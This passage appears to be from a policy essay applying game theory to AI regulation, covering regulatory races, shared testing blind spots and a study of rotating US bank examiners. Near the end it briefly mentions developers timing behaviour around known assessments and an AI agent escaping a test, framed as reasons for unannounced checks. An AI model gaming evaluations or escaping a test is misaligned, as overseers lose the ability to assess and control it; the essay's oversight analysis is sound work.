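Suppose Norway and Canada, which both have cheap hydroelectric power, each want the Californian developer to train its next model there. Each can keep strict safety rules or loosen them. The table gives each country's benefit in jobs, tax revenue and safety, with Norway's first.

| | Canada stays strict | Canada loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Norway stays strict | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
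| Norway loosens | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the countries make this choice only once, Norway does better by loosening no matter what Canada does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if Canada doesn't loosen, and 1 instead of 0 if Canada does. Canada is in the same position, so both loosen and get 1, although both would have got 3 if neither had loosened. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Regulators face the same choice with each new model, so each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose each country stays strict until the other loosens its rules, and then loosens its own permanently. If Norway loosens first, it gets 5 instead of 3 in that round, but 1 instead of 3 in every later round.

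Whether the gain is worth it depends on how much Norway cares about the future. Let *w* be the weight it gives to the next round relative to the present one. The later losses are then worth 2*w* + 2*w*² + 2*w*³ and so on, which adds up to 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Norway has no reason to loosen if

2*w*/(1 − *w*) ≥ 2, which means *w* ≥ 0.5.

So each country must weight the next round at least half as heavily as the present one. More generally, the minimum weight is the immediate gain divided by the sum of that gain and the loss in each later round, which here is 2/(2 + 2).

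The condition requires a weight of only 0.5, but AI makes it harder to meet in several ways, including secrecy. Norway could keep its law but quietly stop inspecting, and Canada might not notice for years. If Canada takes four rounds to find out, Norway collects the extra 2 four times before it loses anything. The condition becomes *w*⁴ ≥ 0.5, so the minimum weight rises to about 0.84.

Rare disasters have a similar effect. Suppose that when both countries are lax, each gets 2.5 in a normal round, but one round in twenty brings a disaster that reduces its payoff by 30. The average is still 1, as in the table. But there is a 60% chance that ten rounds will pass without a disaster, and officials who have never seen one may take 2.5 to be the average. They would then estimate the loss from mutual laxity at 0.5 a round instead of 2, and the minimum weight would rise to 0.8.

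A fast race for advantage makes cooperation between governments harder to sustain in two ways. It increases the payoff for loosening rules first. If that payoff is 9 instead of 5, cooperation requires each government to give the next round a weight of at least 0.75. The race may also be decided before the next round. A government that would normally weight the next round at 0.9 might see an even chance that one developer will have an unbeatable lead by then. Its weight would fall to 0.45, which is too low for cooperation even with the original payoffs.

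Meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation either. If each country expects the other to be lax, both will be lax, no matter how patient they are. Cowen and Sutter make the same point about protection agencies, which can sustain most good outcomes over repeated rounds only if they have the right beliefs about one another.

The threat in this model is also strange for a safety regulator, because Canada would punish Norway by putting Canadians at risk. A more believable threat would be to stop accepting Norwegian test results, which would hurt Norway's developers without lowering Canada's own standards. If losing that recognition reduced Norway's payoff by another 2 in each later round, the minimum weight would fall to a third.

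Regulators may also be unsure how strict they need to be. Mengesha cites experiments, designed with climate change in mind, in which players together had to contribute enough to avert a disaster. When they didn't know where the threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. AI regulators face the same uncertainty, because nobody knows how much testing would prevent a catastrophe.

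Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file, in advance, what they would do in particular AI emergencies. Regulators could use the same idea to declare how they would respond to changes in each other's regulation. If Canada had filed a plan to stop accepting Norwegian tests whenever Norway cut its inspections, Norway would know how Canada would respond before it decided. The filing would do little to stop Norway from cutting inspections secretly unless somebody also counted them.

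### Agreeing on a common standard

Some disagreements between regulators are much easier to settle. Suppose California and New York both want a single form for incident reports, but each prefers its own. A state gets a payoff of 3 if both use its form, 2 if both use the other's, and 0 if they use different forms.

Once both states use New York's form, California would lose 2 by going back to its own, so it has no reason to leave even if it gives no weight to the future. Nobody has to inspect or punish anyone, because a state would gain nothing by secretly using a different form. This is what Caplan and Stringham mean by self-enforcing cooperation.

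California and New York can still disagree over which form to use. They could ask a neutral body to write one, or use California's form for incidents and New York's for safety frameworks. The main risk is delay, since each state may hold out hoping the other gives in.

Many negotiations combine an easy problem with a hard one. Two regulators that agree on how to measure whether an AI agent can break into a network have little reason to abandon that method later. But when they negotiate how much hacking ability to allow, each may be tempted to set a looser limit to attract the developer. It therefore makes sense to agree on the method first, especially since a shared method makes a looser limit easier to spot.

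### Several authorities steering one developer

Authorities can interfere with each other even if none is trying to attract anybody. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed this in 1986 as "common agency", in which several principals try to influence one agent. Each principal chooses the rewards and penalties that are best for itself, given what the others are doing. The principals often do worse than if they had chosen together, because each ignores how its choices affect the others.

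Suppose the Californian developer has 30 safety specialists and divides them between security and privacy in proportion to the fines it faces. A security regulator and a privacy regulator each threaten a fine of $10 million, so 15 specialists work on each subject. The security regulator decides that this is too few and doubles its fine. The developer moves five people, leaving 20 on security and 10 on privacy. The privacy regulator responds by doubling its own fine, and the developer goes back to 15 and 15. It now faces twice the total fines, but security and privacy are no better protected than they were at the start.

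Higher fines might persuade the developer to hire more specialists, in which case the contest would do some good. But few people have these skills, so the developer might hire them away from another company.

Two regulators' rules can also discourage a developer from looking for faults, even if each rule is reasonable by itself. Suppose a safety regulator requires the developer to report every serious fault it finds, while a consumer regulator fines it $500,000 for each fault in a product on sale. If a thorough search costs $1 million and finds ten faults, the developer would pay $6 million in total, including fines. If it didn't search, it might pay nothing.

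The regulators could fix this by agreeing that the consumer regulator will reduce its fine for faults that the developer itself finds and reports. In the first example, they could agree on how many people each subject needs, or set one combined fine. Neither regulator has to give up its powers, but they must discuss penalties before announcing them.

Authorities may do too little as well as too much. If a thorough inspection costs $3 million and every regulator would benefit from the results, each has a reason to wait for another to pay. Making one lead authority responsible for the whole case would solve both problems, but its mistakes could then go uncorrected.

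### Redundancy and shared mistakes

In 1969, the political scientist Martin Landau defended overlapping agencies against reformers who saw duplication as waste and wanted to merge them. He argued that engineers duplicate parts on purpose. A machine with two unreliable brakes can be safer than a machine with one good brake, as long as the two don't fail together. He thought American government worked similarly, with two chambers of Congress, separate courts and separate states, so that an error in one place would not bring down the whole.

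The condition about failing together matters a great deal for AI. If several authorities use the same test and it has a blind spot, they will all miss the same dangerous models. In the table, each authority's miss rate stays at 10%, and only the share of misses caused by the shared blind spot varies.

| Dangerous models that the shared blind spot hides | Missed by one authority | Missed by both of two | Missed by all three of three |
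|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 10% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 8% | 10% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

In the last row, the shared test misses 8% of dangerous models, so no authority catches them. Each authority also misses about 2.2% of the remaining 92% for its own reasons, for a total of 10%. A second authority catches nearly all the models that the first missed for its own reasons, but none that the shared test missed. The public pays for two examinations and gets a fifth fewer misses, instead of nine-tenths fewer, and a third examination adds almost nothing.

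Regulators are likely to share blind spots because few organisations can test frontier models. Two regulators may hire the same contractor, use the same published test questions or let the same model grade the answers. In 2026 Meta and Google each reported a testing failure that involved the same contractor.

Examiners may also become less careful when they know another authority is checking. If two authorities each miss 35% of dangerous models as a result, and their mistakes are unrelated, about 12% will get past both, which is more than the 10% a single careful authority would have missed.

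Authorities need a common method before they can recognize each other's results, but they will then make the same mistakes. A reasonable compromise would be for each authority to run one shared test, so that everyone can compare results, and one test of its own design that it does not show to the others in advance. It should use a different contractor for its own test if it can find one.

### State and federal bank examiners

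State and federal examiners take turns examining American banks, and this rotation offers rare evidence of what happens when two authorities share a job for years and keep disagreeing. A 1994 law introduced it to spare banks both examinations in the same year. The examiners alternate every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller banks.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) studies the rotation from 1996 to 2010. The schedule determined whose turn it was regardless of the bank's health, so a consistent gap between the two sets of ratings had to come from the examiners rather than the banks.

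Examiners grade a bank from 1, the best, to 5, based on its capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market risk. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners made 38%. Among downgrades to 3 or worse, the federal share was 69%. The gap was widest for management, which is probably the hardest part to measure and so leaves the most room for judgment.

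State examiners gave 55% of the upgrades, reversing some of the federal downgrades. On average, a bank's rating got worse after a federal examination and partly recovered after a state one.

Banks changed their behaviour too. After a federal examination, they held more capital, reported more bad loans and made less profit, but their lending growth did not slow. Some began adjusting their accounts in the six months before federal examiners were due. An AI developer that knew the date of its next strict assessment could similarly adjust its behaviour beforehand, so at least some assessments should be unannounced.

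The difference in strictness seems to have done harm. States with a larger gap had more bank failures, and their banks repaid less of the money the government lent them in the financial crisis. Banks whose state and federal ratings differed by one standard deviation more were 40% more likely to fall into serious trouble later. Agarwal and colleagues think that mild state examinations delayed banks in fixing their problems, but they concede that they cannot prove this because lenient examiners were not assigned to states at random. In their 2013 abstract, they wrote that inconsistency harms regulation, but in the version published a year later (Agarwal and colleagues, 2014), they wrote only that it "may" do so.

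State regulators objected to the study. Their association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, sent the researchers a letter commenting on an early version (CSBS 2012). American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that the regulators disputed some of the data and complained that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system, which supplies some of the federal examiners. That connection is fair to mention, but it doesn't explain why the gap was larger in some states than in others.

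Corruption does not seem to explain the gap either, because states where more examiners later took jobs in finance were stricter. The local economy mattered most. The gap grew by about half when a state's unemployment rose by one standard deviation, presumably because state officials feared that a tough rating would lead to job losses. States that spent more on training had a smaller gap.

The banking arrangement fits the definition of stability fairly well. Neither side absorbed the other in the 15 years the study covers, and neither could ignore the other's turn to examine a bank. A disagreement ended at the next examination, or at least passed to the other regulator. The arrangement probably lasted because the law set whose turn it was, so the examiners never had to agree about a bank. It does worse on undercutting, since state examiners softened federal ratings and more new banks appeared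 in the lenient states.

The rotation also made supervision milder overall. Agarwal and colleagues compared banks before and after they entered the rotation with similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Ratings improved once the federal examiner came only every other time, and banks held slightly less capital. The banks also had less paperwork, which was the purpose of the law.

If California and the federal government took turns examining frontier developers, California would probably be more lenient, at least in a recession, because many developers have their headquarters there and their employees pay the state a lot of tax. If a state examiner excused a serious fault, a federal examiner might not review it for another year, and the developer could release several more models in the meantime.

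The researchers suggest that such systems should let the more distant regulator step in early, especially in hard times and with large banks. The American rotation already has a rule of this kind, which removes a bank after a rating of 3 or worse. But when it is the state's turn, the state examiner gives that rating and can keep the bank in the rotation by generously giving it a 2. An AI scheme could avoid this by using a trigger that neither examiner controls, such as an agent's escape from a test.
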